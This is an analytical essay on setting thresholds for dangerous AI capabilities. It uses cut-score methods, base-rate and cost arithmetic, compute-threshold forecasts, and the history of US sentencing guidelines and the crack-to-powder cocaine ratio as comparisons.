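In Masters and Al-Wardy's example, the judges accept cut scores from 35 to 45 and failure rates from 6% to 18%. The line meets the curve at 37.62, where about 15% of candidates fail.

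The method needs one change for AI models. A higher cut score fails more students but flags fewer models, so the line has to run from the lowest cut and lowest trigger rate to the highest cut and highest trigger rate. Suppose models' scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the judges accept cuts from 60 to 90 and trigger rates from 10% to 30%. At a cut score of c:

- the percentage of models flagged is 100 − c
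- the height of the compromise line is 10 + (c − 60) × 20/30

The two are equal at c = 78, where the test flags 22% of models.

This calculation doesn't include any measure of harm. The judges may have considered harm when they chose their limits, but the method would give the same cut score if the 100 questions were about a harmless subject. If the judges want less work and halve their limits on the trigger rate, to between 5% and 15%, the cut score rises to about 86 and the trigger rate falls to about 14%. A model that scores 80 would then no longer be reviewed.

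Real judges also change their limits. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* describes a panel that set limits for the written Korean Medical Licensing Examination. The panel at first accepted cut scores from 61.4% to 70.4% and failure rates from 3.43% to 11.3%, which gave a pass mark of 208 out of 320 and a failure rate of 7.92%. After two rounds of standard setting, its upper limits had fallen to 66.7% for the cut score and 10.1% for the failure rate. The pass mark fell to 204, and the resulting failure rate to 6.68%.

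*Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty* argues that failing a fixed share of candidates is unfair only if one year's group differs significantly from another's, which it considers unlikely for students. AI developers, however, are trying to produce such a difference. Suppose the weakest models disappear and next year's scores spread evenly from 40 to 100. With the judges' original limits, the compromise cut rises from 78 to about 84 and the trigger rate from 22% to about 26%. A model that scores 80 would need a review in the first year but not in the second. If every model scores above 90, the method gives no answer, because every cut the judges accept would flag every model.

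Hofstee's method works better as a check. *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* proposes that judges first set a pass mark by rating the questions, then use Hofstee's method to confirm that the mark and the failure rate are acceptable. A developer could likewise set a cut score from expert tests or uplift trials and then count the alarms. If there are too many, it can hire more reviewers or shorten the reviews before it considers raising the cut score.

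Brundage and colleagues suggest also reducing the load through triage, with technically knowledgeable regulators who can grant exemptions quickly. The regulator with eight review places could set a low cut score that flags 20 models, spend two days on each, and exempt 12. It would then miss a dangerous model only if the model scored below the cut or the regulator wrongly exempted it.

### Four explanations of a 14% trigger rate

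We can infer little from a trigger rate about how many models are dangerous, because it depends on the test as well as the base rate. It varies with the test's sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of models without the capability that it flags).

Trigger rate = sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

For a base rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, this gives 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, or 14%. Very different situations give the same figure. If evaluators test 200 models and flag 28 of them, any row of this table could be true:

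| Base rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 14% | 100% | 0% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | – | 14% | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 40% | 35% | 0% | 28 | 0 | 52 |

The developer sees 28 alarms whether the base rate is zero or 40%. It has restricted 28 harmless models if the rate is zero, and released 52 dangerous ones if the rate is 40%.

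An evaluator who knew both properties of the test could work backwards to the base rate:

Base rate = (trigger rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Small errors in the inputs can greatly change the estimated base rate. With a trigger rate of 14% and a sensitivity of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 5% implies a base rate of about 11%, one of 10% implies 5%, and one of 12% implies under 3%. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely would require many models known to lack the capability. The trigger rate is also uncertain, since if 7 of 50 models set off the alarm, the long-run rate could be from about 6% to 27%.

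### How many alarms are true

The same quantities determine how much an alarm means. The share of alarms that are true is:

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ trigger rate

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen drew attention to this dependence in 1955, in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*. They were writing about psychological tests, but the arithmetic is the same for AI models. For a test with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate:

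| Base rate | Trigger rate | Share of alarms that are true | Share of unflagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

When the base rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the trigger rate barely changes, so nobody counting alarms would notice, even though the share of alarms that are true rises more than ninefold.

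The table also shows how likely the test is to lose credibility. At a base rate of 1%, the chance that the first ten alarms are all false is about 42%, compared with only about 2% at a base rate of 5%. After ten false alarms, a manager will find the test hard to defend, even if it is working as designed.

Meehl and Rosen also pointed out that a fairly accurate test can make more errors than no test when the condition is rare. At a base rate of 5%, this test misclassifies 10% of models, while assuming that every model is safe misclassifies only 5%. But all the errors from that assumption are misses, while 19 of every 20 errors from the test are false alarms, so comparing total errors is fair only if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

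### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, given everything the developer knows. Let F be the cost of restricting a model that lacks it, and M the cost of failing to restrict a model that has it, each measured against the right decision. Restricting the model costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it unrestricted costs p × M. Restricting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

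p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when p exceeds 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it should act when p exceeds 1%.

Suppose restrictions cost $50 million in staff time and lost sales, whether or not the model is dangerous. Suppose also that an unrestricted dangerous model has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that does $500 billion in damage, and that restrictions would prevent the attack. Restricting a dangerous model then averts $5 billion of expected harm. F is $50 million, and M is $4.95 billion, because avoiding the harm would have cost $50 million. The developer should act when p exceeds 1%. If restrictions would stop only half of such attacks, p must exceed 2%. If they would stop all of them but the chance of an attack is 0.1%, p must exceed 10%. A developer therefore can't use the rule without some estimate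 of how often dangerous models lead to attacks.

The rule also shows when a test is worth running. At a base rate of 5%, a flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one 0.6%. A developer that restricts any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous would restrict the flagged models and release the others. With a cutoff of 0.1% it would restrict them all, and with a cutoff of 50% it would restrict none. In the last two cases the test doesn't change the decision, so the developer could save the money or find a more accurate test.

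Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, centred on 80 for models with the capability and on 50 for those without it, and that the base rate is 5%. The rule then sets the cut score at the point where the probability of danger reaches F ÷ (F + M).

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act above | Cut score | Trigger rate | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
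| 99 times | 1% | 57 | 31% | 3% |
| 9 times | 10% | 69 | 10% | 17% |
| Equal | 50% | 79 | 3% | 47% |

Here the developer starts by deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, then calculates the trigger rate. A developer that starts from a trigger rate also makes that comparison, usually without knowing it. Flagging only 10% of models in this example means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the base rate is really 1%, the same trigger rate means treating a miss as about 80 times as bad. Without the base rate, the developer can't tell which of these judgements it has made.

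The rule has practical weaknesses. M may include thousands of deaths, which many people would not want to convert into dollars. F falls partly on people other than the developer, such as security staff who lose a tool for preventing attacks. The developer still has to guess the base rate. But the rule requires the developer to state these guesses separately, so a critic can challenge the one that matters most.

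### When a developer cannot rule out danger

If a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, a developer should act even when it thinks a model is probably not dangerous. Developers do this by applying safeguards whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, after an uplift trial gave a result too close to the threshold to rule out a crossing.

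OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyberattacks, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

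On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. By then the company had stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

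By OpenAI's own judgement, then, the August alarm was true. The new evidence is much closer to the danger than a benchmark score is, although the Critical level refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's account of these expert tests describes one browser and one operating system. A single confirmed alarm is also weak evidence of how reliable the rule is in general, because by the usual 95% standard, one true alarm out of one is consistent with as few as 5% of such alarms being true.

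The disruption from the precaution is hard to isolate. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to the Hugging Face break-in. It also expects its safeguards to interrupt legitimate work at first, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI compares the August decision to one it made in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. OpenAI then announced stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. Doubts about biology are harder to settle because nobody can safely let a novice try to make a pathogen, whereas OpenAI could let Astra attack a real browser in isolation and see whether it succeeded. A precaution in biology may therefore last for years without anyone finding out whether it was necessary.

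A developer can justify acting on weaker evidence when the action is temporary. In the earlier example, if a few weeks' delay costs $5 million instead of $50 million, the probability needed to justify it falls from 1% to 0.1%, as long as the delay averts the same harm. It is most plausible that a short delay would do so when the developer can't undo its mistake, for instance after publishing a model's weights.

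A "cannot rule out" standard still requires a chosen confidence level, because no finite set of tests can reduce the probability of danger to zero. Suppose a score of 70 marks the dangerous capability and a model's measured score has a standard error of 5 points. A developer that requires 95% confidence that the model is below 70 must flag every model that scores above about 62. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, lowering the cutoff from 70 to 62 raises the trigger rate from 30% to 38%. With a standard error of 10 points, the cutoff falls to about 54 and the trigger rate rises to 46%.

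Requiring safeguards unless tests rule out danger gives developers a good reason to improve their tests, since a more precise test lets them clear more models. If developers had to act only on proof of danger, imprecise tests would benefit them. Once the tests are too easy to rule out danger for any new model, a developer has to apply the safeguards to all new models or find a harder test, as OpenAI did with its newer set of software flaws.

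### Counting models above a training-compute threshold

Regulators can forecast years ahead how many alarms a threshold for training computation will raise. They can also apply such a threshold without testing what a model can do, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations until the government revoked the order.

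Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed these lines. They first projected the total computation available for AI, with a median growth of about 4.1 times a year. They then assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

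| Year | Total above 10<sup>25</sup> by year's end | Total above 10<sup>26</sup> by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Under the lower threshold, a regulator able to review 20 new models a year could not keep up in 2025, when the medians imply 22 new models, or in 2028, when they imply 48. Under the higher threshold, it could keep up until 2027, when there would be 23 new models. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would keep the number at about 15 a year. Kumar and Manning think this stability may appeal to regulators, but say the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of computation or from a model's position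 relative to the frontier.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020–2023, and their intervals contained every observed count. This is a weak test, because they built the method with data from the same years. They relied on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many smaller models, so counts for thresholds far below the frontier are more likely to be too low than too high.

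Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used the same database with a different method and got a similar median for 10<sup>26</sup>, about 30 models by the start of 2027. The estimate was about 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed. For 2030, the median was 235, with 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions built on it as one model, so a regulator that treats each version separately would have more work.

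Uncertainty about computation inflates these counts in the same way as uncertainty about scores. A list from Epoch AI that runs to about mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10<sup>25</sup>. It mentions another 22 that are probably below that threshold, though Epoch AI can't confidently rule them out. A regulator that included those would flag 55 models, two-thirds more. Many companies don't disclose their training computation, and when Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, the result is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

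Forecasts for 10<sup>26</sup> also assume that developers keep getting better models from larger training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He credited many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring computation. A commenter pointed out that McCandlish said only "most", so the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>.

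A model can also make up for less training by doing more computation when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Neither the EU's rule nor the revoked American one counts the computation a model does when it answers.

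People who worry about workload and people who worry about misses therefore want to move the threshold in opposite directions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it regularly. The EU can change its threshold but has no automatic formula for doing so. Anthropic used to support 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point in California but has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026.

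A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the review workload steady but can miss a growing number of dangerous models. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and training a model with a dangerous capability takes the same amount today. If better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds each year, it falls to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, the threshold rises to 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> by then. A developer could then train a model with that capability using less than one-hundredth of the computation that would trigger a review.

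Anthropic (2026) proposes to limit the workload by exempting smaller companies. Its rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This avoids raising the compute threshold for large companies, but it would miss a small developer that learned to train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic thinks the computation needed for dangerous models may fall, and that regulators may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

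## How sentencing guidelines set severity levels from past practice and guesswork

American sentencing commissions also had to set severity levels without tested baselines when they began work more than forty years ago. Sentencing guidelines assign each crime a level, which carries a range of punishment. When the commissions wrote the first guidelines, nobody had established how long a prison sentence for a given crime had to be to deter others or protect the public, and judges disagreed about how long a sentence each crime deserved. The commissions relied on their own judgement, prison capacity and average past sentences. Judges, researchers and the commissions have since had time to learn how those choices worked.

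### Minnesota's limit on prison places

Minnesota's guidelines took effect in 1980. The state's commission used its own judgement to rank offences by seriousness and sorted them into ten levels. A grid then combined the level with the offender's criminal record to give a recommended sentence. The commission also decided that the guidelines should keep the state's prisons within 95% of capacity, and it projected how many prisoners each draft would produce.

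The number of prisoners eventually settles at yearly admissions multiplied by the average number of years served. Suppose a state has 2,000 places, so the limit is 1,900. If 700 people a year enter prison and stay for three years on average, the state will end up with 2,100 prisoners. The commission has to cut admissions to about 633 a year or the average stay to about 2.7 years. A commissioner who wants longer terms for robbery must shorten the terms for other crimes.

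A limit based on prison capacity resembles a regulator's limit on how many AI models it can review. The prison limit makes commissioners compare crimes with one another, but it doesn't show how much prison time any of them needs. If the state builds another prison, the limit rises even though the seriousness of the crimes hasn't changed.

Congress refused to impose such a limit on federal sentences. A Senate committee voted 15 to 1 against an amendment meant to stop the guidelines from increasing the prison population. Nagel (1990), one of the federal commission's first members, writes in *Structuring Sentencing Discretion* that the commission considered the effect on prisons but did not let it determine the right sentence. The commission therefore needed another basis for setting sentences.

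### From 10,500 case reports to offence levels

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, mainly because studies had found that similar offenders received very different federal sentences. The Commission first tried to base its guidelines on the harm each crime caused. A July 1986 draft tried to measure every increment of harm and add punishment for each. Commissioners and staff tested it for four months and rejected it because it was extremely complex and often produced illogical sentences. People also generally don't consider three offences three times as serious as one, so harms can't simply be added together.

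The Commission then used past practice as a "numerical anchor" for the guidelines (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 1987). Its staff converted past sentences into severity levels in five steps.

1. They drew a sample of 11,000 defendants convicted in the year to September 1985. Probation officials returned detailed reports on 10,500 of them.
2. They asked the Bureau of Prisons how long each person had served or would probably serve. Prisoners at the time served only 58% of their sentences on average, because the Parole Commission released many of them early.
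3. They estimated how long a first-time offender convicted at trial would typically spend in prison for each type of offence. The data contained few such people, so the staff used a statistical model to infer the figure from other cases.
4. They divided terms longer than a year by 0.85, because prisoners under the new system could earn about 15% off for good behaviour.
5. They matched the result to the nearest of 43 levels.

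For example, the fourth step changes 15.3 months in prison to 18 months, the middle of the range for level 14 (15 to 21 months). Adding six levels roughly doubles a sentence, so each level adds about 12% (2<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 1.12). A first-time offender who robbed a bank of $5,000 was at about level 21, or 37 to 46 months. Carrying a weapon added three or four levels, and pleading guilty subtracted about as many.

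These figures were less exact than they looked. Nagel explains that many people sentenced in 1985 were still in prison when the staff did their calculations, so their release dates had to be assumed. A sample from 1980 would have included more completed terms but missed later changes in drug and white-collar crime. AI developers face the same trade-off, because the newest models are the most relevant but have had the least time to cause harm. Richard Berk, who chaired the Commission's research advisers, warned in January 1987 that taking the "typical" sentences literally would be a misuse of the results. He recommended treating each as a range.

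A more serious problem was that the Commission averaged only the sentences of people who went to prison. Alschuler (2005) points out in *Disparity*, a long critique of the guidelines, that more than 40% of federal offenders had received some other punishment. By the Commission's own figures, judges imprisoned only 24% of first-time offenders convicted at trial of a simple embezzlement of less than $1,500, and those imprisoned served about five months. The average across all such offenders was just over a month, so a guideline of five months for everyone would have quadrupled it.

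The Commission knew this and lowered the levels for crimes that had rarely led to prison. But Alschuler says it decided how far to lower them by "guesswork". Nagel reports internal projections in which the share of fraud offenders who avoid prison falls from 59% to 24%, and the share of tax offenders from 57% to 3%. The Commission wanted prison to be more certain for these crimes, so we can't tell from the projections how much of the change came from policy and how much from a poor correction.

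### Where the Commission left past practice

The Commission never meant to copy the averages everywhere. Its 1987 account describes several departures:

| Offence | What past cases showed | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement, fraud and tax evasion | Much lower sentences than for equivalent thefts | Raised them to match theft, which it lowered slightly |
| Robbery of an individual | Lower sentences than for bank robbery, even after adjusting for other factors | Treated the two almost alike, because it found no good reason for the gap |
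| Murder, aggravated assault and rape | Sentences that the Commission considered too low | Raised them substantially |
| Firearms offences | No pattern that the statistics could explain | Read case reports, consulted practitioners and worked out a rationale |
| National defence offences | Too few prosecutions to analyse | Used the statutes and anecdotal evidence |
| Drug trafficking | An average of about 23 months served | Raised sentences to fit a new Act of Congress |

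The phrase "based on past practice" therefore covers methods ranging from a statistical estimate to a handful of anecdotes. It is also possible that most guidelines follow past practice but most defendants are sentenced under ones that don't. The Commission deliberately raised sentences for drug crimes and for most kinds of economic crime. By Alschuler's figures, drug crimes made up 40.4% of the federal caseload and economic crimes 21.6%.

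Baron-Evans (2008), in *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough*, likewise argues that the most often used guidelines aren't based on evidence about earlier sentences or on later research. She was writing to help defence lawyers win shorter sentences, but the Commission's own account supports her on drug crimes.

### A compromise between desert and crime control

Stephen Breyer, an original commissioner who later joined the Supreme Court, defended relying on past practice as a compromise between people with rival theories of punishment. Some thought offenders should get the punishment they deserved, based on the harm they caused and how much they were to blame. Others wanted whatever sentence would best prevent crime, by deterring people or by keeping dangerous offenders locked up.

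The Commission argued along the same lines in 1987. Supporters of just deserts could not agree on exactly what each crime deserved, and supporters of crime control lacked the data to calculate which sentences would prevent crime. Both could accept the distinctions that judges and legislators had made over many years. The Commission thought the two theories usually led to similar sentences, so it saw the debate as largely academic.

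Nagel also gives practical reasons for basing the guidelines on past sentences. Judges would accept a reform more readily if it resembled what they already did, and the link would reassure people who feared a general increase. Critics of the 1986 draft had complained that nothing justified its numbers, and the Commission expected a reference point to make the new ones more credible. These are reasons why people might accept the numbers, which they could do even if the numbers were wrong.

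She also gives several arguments against relying on the averages. One that is hard to answer is that an average combines sentences that judges chose for different purposes. Suppose one judge gives a robber 12 months because he seems likely to reform, and another gives a similar robber 60 months to keep him away from the public. The average is 36 months, which neither judge considered right. Many of the old sentences had also aimed at rehabilitation, which Congress rejected in the new law as a reason for imprisonment.

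Averages also preserve any unfairness that most judges shared. If judges had long been lenient towards embezzlers, a guideline based on the average would make that leniency uniform. The Commission corrected this leniency because it compared embezzlement with theft and because Congress had asked for higher white-collar sentences. It could not have known from the averages alone which of the two crimes had the wrong sentence.

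### Five grams of crack and 500 grams of powder

Congress set the starting points for drug crimes in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986. The Act requires at least five or ten years in prison for a first trafficking offence, depending on the drug and its weight. It treated crack, a smokable form of cocaine that people make by cooking the powder, far more severely than the powder itself:

| Minimum sentence | Powder cocaine | Crack cocaine | Ratio |
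|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 500 g | 5 g | 100 to 1 |
| Ten years | 5 kg | 50 g | 100 to 1 |

Legislators meant the weights to identify a trafficker's role. The ten-year minimum was for "major" traffickers, such as the heads of organisations, and the five-year minimum was for "serious" ones, such as the managers of street sales. Staff of a House subcommittee asked drug enforcement agents and prosecutors what quantities people in these roles would handle, but the subcommittee held no hearings on the numbers. Its bill set the crack thresholds at 20 and 100 grams, a powder-to-crack ratio of 50 to 1. A bill introduced for the Reagan administration used 20 to 1. The Senate chose 100 to 1, and Congress left no record of why.

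Some senators wanted a higher ratio because they believed crack was more addictive than powder, more closely linked to violence, and cheap enough to spread quickly among the young. Those are reasons to punish crack more severely, but they don't explain why the factor should be 100 rather than 20 or 50. The twofold and fivefold lines for AI progress have the same weakness.

Congress acted quickly after Len Bias, a college basketball star, died of cocaine poisoning in June 1986. Work on the sentencing provisions began in August, and the Act became law on 27 October. Eric Sterling, who helped draft much of it as a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, told the Sentencing Commission in 1993 that Bias's death was instrumental in the development of the crack laws, and he described the death as a crack overdose. But a teammate who was with Bias that night had testified in court a year after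 the death that they had snorted powder cocaine.

Members of Congress noticed the haste at the time. Senator Charles Mathias complained that none of them had had enough opportunity to study the package. Representative Trent Lott warned that they might end up with a patchwork that didn't fit together.

### Seventeen levels from two weights

The Commission now had two weights for each drug, and it built a whole table from them. It placed the five-year weights at level 26 and the ten-year weights at level 32, then added steps above, below and between them. The ratio of 100 to 1 applied throughout. These are some of the cocaine entries as they stood in the early 1990s, with ranges for first-time offenders:

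| Crack | Powder | Level | Prison range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 g or less | 25 g or less | 12 | 10–16 months |
| 5 g | 500 g | 26 | 63–78 months |
| 50 g | 5 kg | 32 | 121–151 months |
| 15 kg or more | 1,500 kg or more | 42 | 30 years to life |

Only the table's two middle rows use weights from the Act. Between those rows, a tenfold increase in weight doubles the sentence. At smaller weights, the sentence changes more sharply. Going from 500 to 50 grams of powder lowers the offence by ten levels and cuts the sentence by about two-thirds.

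The table also sets how much longer sentences are for crack than for the same weight of powder cocaine. At 50 grams, crack is at level 32 and powder is at level 16. Sentences double every six levels, so a 16-level difference multiplies the sentence by 2<sup>16/6</sup>, or about 6.3. In 1993, the median sentence for defendants with roughly 50 to 150 grams was 120 months for crack and 18 months for powder, a similar ratio of 6.7.

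The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Impact of the Sentencing Guidelines on the Certainty and Severity of Punishment*, part of a review of the first fifteen years, says the 1987 documents don't discuss why the Commission extended the drug weights across what became 17 levels. The Commission may have wanted punishment to rise in proportion to the amount sold. It may also have wanted to avoid cliffs, where going from 499 to 501 grams adds years to a sentence. According to the review, no other decision by the Commission had "such a profound impact on the federal prison population".

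The extra levels avoid sudden jumps in sentence length, but they added no evidence about which traffickers were dangerous, because the Commission had derived them from the same two weights. A developer that turned one doubtful cut score into 17 risk levels would have the same problem.

Because the weight of the sugar or paper carrying LSD counted towards the sentence, a dealer who sold the drug in sugar cubes faced a sentence three times as severe as one who sold the same quantity on blotter paper, and 19 times as severe as one who sold it pure. Alschuler cites this as his main example of a rule that treats similar offenders differently. The Supreme Court upheld counting the carrier's weight in 1991. The Commission later based its LSD guideline on the number of doses, but the carrier's weight still counted towards the minimum sentences set by Congress.

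### Whether weight identified the leaders

Congress had chosen the weights to identify leaders and managers, so researchers could check whether the weights did so. The Commission took a 5% sample of drug cases sentenced in the 1992 fiscal year and classified defendants by what they had done. It found that 59.6% of crack defendants were street-level dealers or their bodyguards, and only 5.5% were high-level traffickers. Among powder defendants, the shares were 31.2% and 9.2%.

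The thresholds explain much of this. Five grams of crack made 10 to 50 doses and sold for $225 to $750 in total. The 500 grams of powder that led to the same minimum sentence made 2,500 to 5,000 doses and sold for $32,500 to $50,000. A person with five grams of crack was therefore much more likely to be selling on a street corner than supervising other sellers.

In one case, two people bought about 255 grams of powder cocaine and cooked it into about 88 grams of crack. They were unhappy with the yield and went back to their supplier, and the police arrested them all. Under the guidelines, the supplier faced 33 to 41 months in prison, while the customers faced 121 to 151 months for crack they had made from his powder.

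The senators were right that crack cases involved weapons more often than powder cases. In 1993, courts punished 27.9% of crack defendants for a weapon, either through a guideline increase or a separate conviction, compared with 15.1% of powder defendants. But 72% of crack defendants received no such punishment, so treating crack as a sign of a weapon would have been wrong most of the time. It was also unnecessary, since the guidelines already raised sentences for people who had a weapon or a criminal record.

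Such findings led the Commission to report in 1995, 1997 and 2002 that the ratio did not reflect how harmful the two drugs were. In 1995 it passed an amendment to treat them equally, which Congress rejected. In 1997 it suggested a range of thresholds that would have narrowed the gap by raising the weights for crack and lowering those for powder. In 2002 it proposed a ratio of 20 to 1. Congress had not acted on either of the later proposals when the fifteen-year review appeared.

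### Forecasts and later sentences

The Commission also forecast the effects of its guidelines in 1987. It ran projections of the prison population with low and high growth, and with different assumptions about how often judges would depart from the guidelines and how lawyers would bargain. For drug offenders, it divided the expected rise in average time served into three parts:

| Step | Average time for drug offenders |
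|---|---|
| Past practice | 23 months |
| After adding the minimum sentences in the 1986 Act | 48 months |
| After adding a rule for career offenders | 57 months |
| After adding the guidelines themselves | 58 months |

On this forecast, the guidelines would add only one month. Drug offenders sentenced in 2001 could expect to serve 73 months, and the fifteen-year review attributed about 18 of those to guideline increases above the legal minimums. The two analyses used different methods and covered different offenders, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of the forecast's error. But the gap is large, and the table that extended the weights beyond the Act is an obvious possible cause.

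Average prison time for federal offenders sent to prison rose from 26 months in 1986 to 59 months in 1992. The share of offenders who received simple probation fell from 29% in 1987 to 14% in 1991. New laws, the end of parole and a changing mix of crimes contributed, but the review concluded that the guidelines had a significant effect of their own.

### *Kimbrough* and the 18-to-1 ratio

At first judges had to follow the guidelines except in unusual cases. In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised the punishment. The Court made the guidelines advisory.

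In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court then considered whether a judge could reject the crack ratio itself. Derrick Kimbrough had pleaded guilty to offences involving crack, powder and a gun. His guideline range was 228 to 270 months. The judge calculated that it would have been 97 to 106 months if all the cocaine had been powder, and sentenced him to 180 months, the lowest term the law allowed. The Court upheld the sentence. It noted that the Commission had based its crack levels on the 1986 Act instead of its usual study of past sentences.

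In *Gall v. United States*, decided on the same day, the Court described the guidelines as based on careful study of thousands of sentences, but added that some guidelines were not. Baron-Evans advises lawyers to ask where each guideline came from, because a judge now has more reason to depart from one that lacks evidence. People can treat a threshold of doubtful origin in the same way, using it as a starting point but giving it less weight than one with better support.

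*Kimbrough* let judges disagree with the ratio but did not set a new one. Congress changed it in 2010 with the Fair Sentencing Act, which raised the crack thresholds to 28 grams for the five-year minimum sentence and 280 grams for the ten-year minimum. The five-year threshold for powder cocaine is 500 grams, so the ratio is now about 18 to 1. For someone with 50 grams of crack, a general reduction in 2007 had already lowered the guideline from level 32 to level 30. The 2010 change lowered it to level 26, which cut the sentence by about another 35%.

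The 18-to-1 ratio between crack and powder cocaine was a political compromise between senators who wanted equal treatment and senators who would accept 20 to 1. Congress had concluded from research on roles, doses and weapons that 100 to 1 was too high, but the research didn't show exactly what the ratio should be instead.

### Reoffending after shorter crack sentences

A 2007 change to the guidelines allowed a more direct test. The Commission lowered most crack offences by two levels, which shortens a sentence by about 20%, and let people already in prison apply for the reduction. It then compared prisoners released early under the new rule with similar crack offenders who had served their full terms before the change. Over five years, 43.3% of the early-release group and 47.8% of the other group reoffended, counting breaches of supervision as well as new crimes. The difference was not statistically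 significant.

The result gives no sign that serving the last part of the old sentences made these people less likely to reoffend. It is good evidence by the standards of this history, because it measures what happened after release and doesn't depend on what the guideline recommended.

However, early release wasn't random. A judge could refuse a reduction to someone who seemed dangerous, so the early-release group may have been safer to begin with. The study also tested only a modest cut in long sentences, so its findings might not hold if judges halved them. It couldn't show whether shorter sentences encouraged other people to sell crack.

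### When almost all methamphetamine is pure

A threshold can lose its meaning even if no one changes it, as happened with methamphetamine. The law sets the weight thresholds for pure methamphetamine at one-tenth of those for a mixture. High purity once suggested that a dealer was close to the source, because each seller down the chain tended to dilute the drug.

In the Commission's review of cases from the 2022 fiscal year, the methamphetamine that laboratories had tested was more than 90% pure on average, so purity could no longer distinguish an importer from a street dealer. Sentences could still depend on whether the drug had been tested, because prosecutors need a laboratory test to prove purity, and the guidelines treat pure methamphetamine like ten times the weight of a mixture. Where ten times the weight doubles the sentence, a dealer whose drugs were tested could face twice the sentence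 of a dealer with an identical bag that was not.

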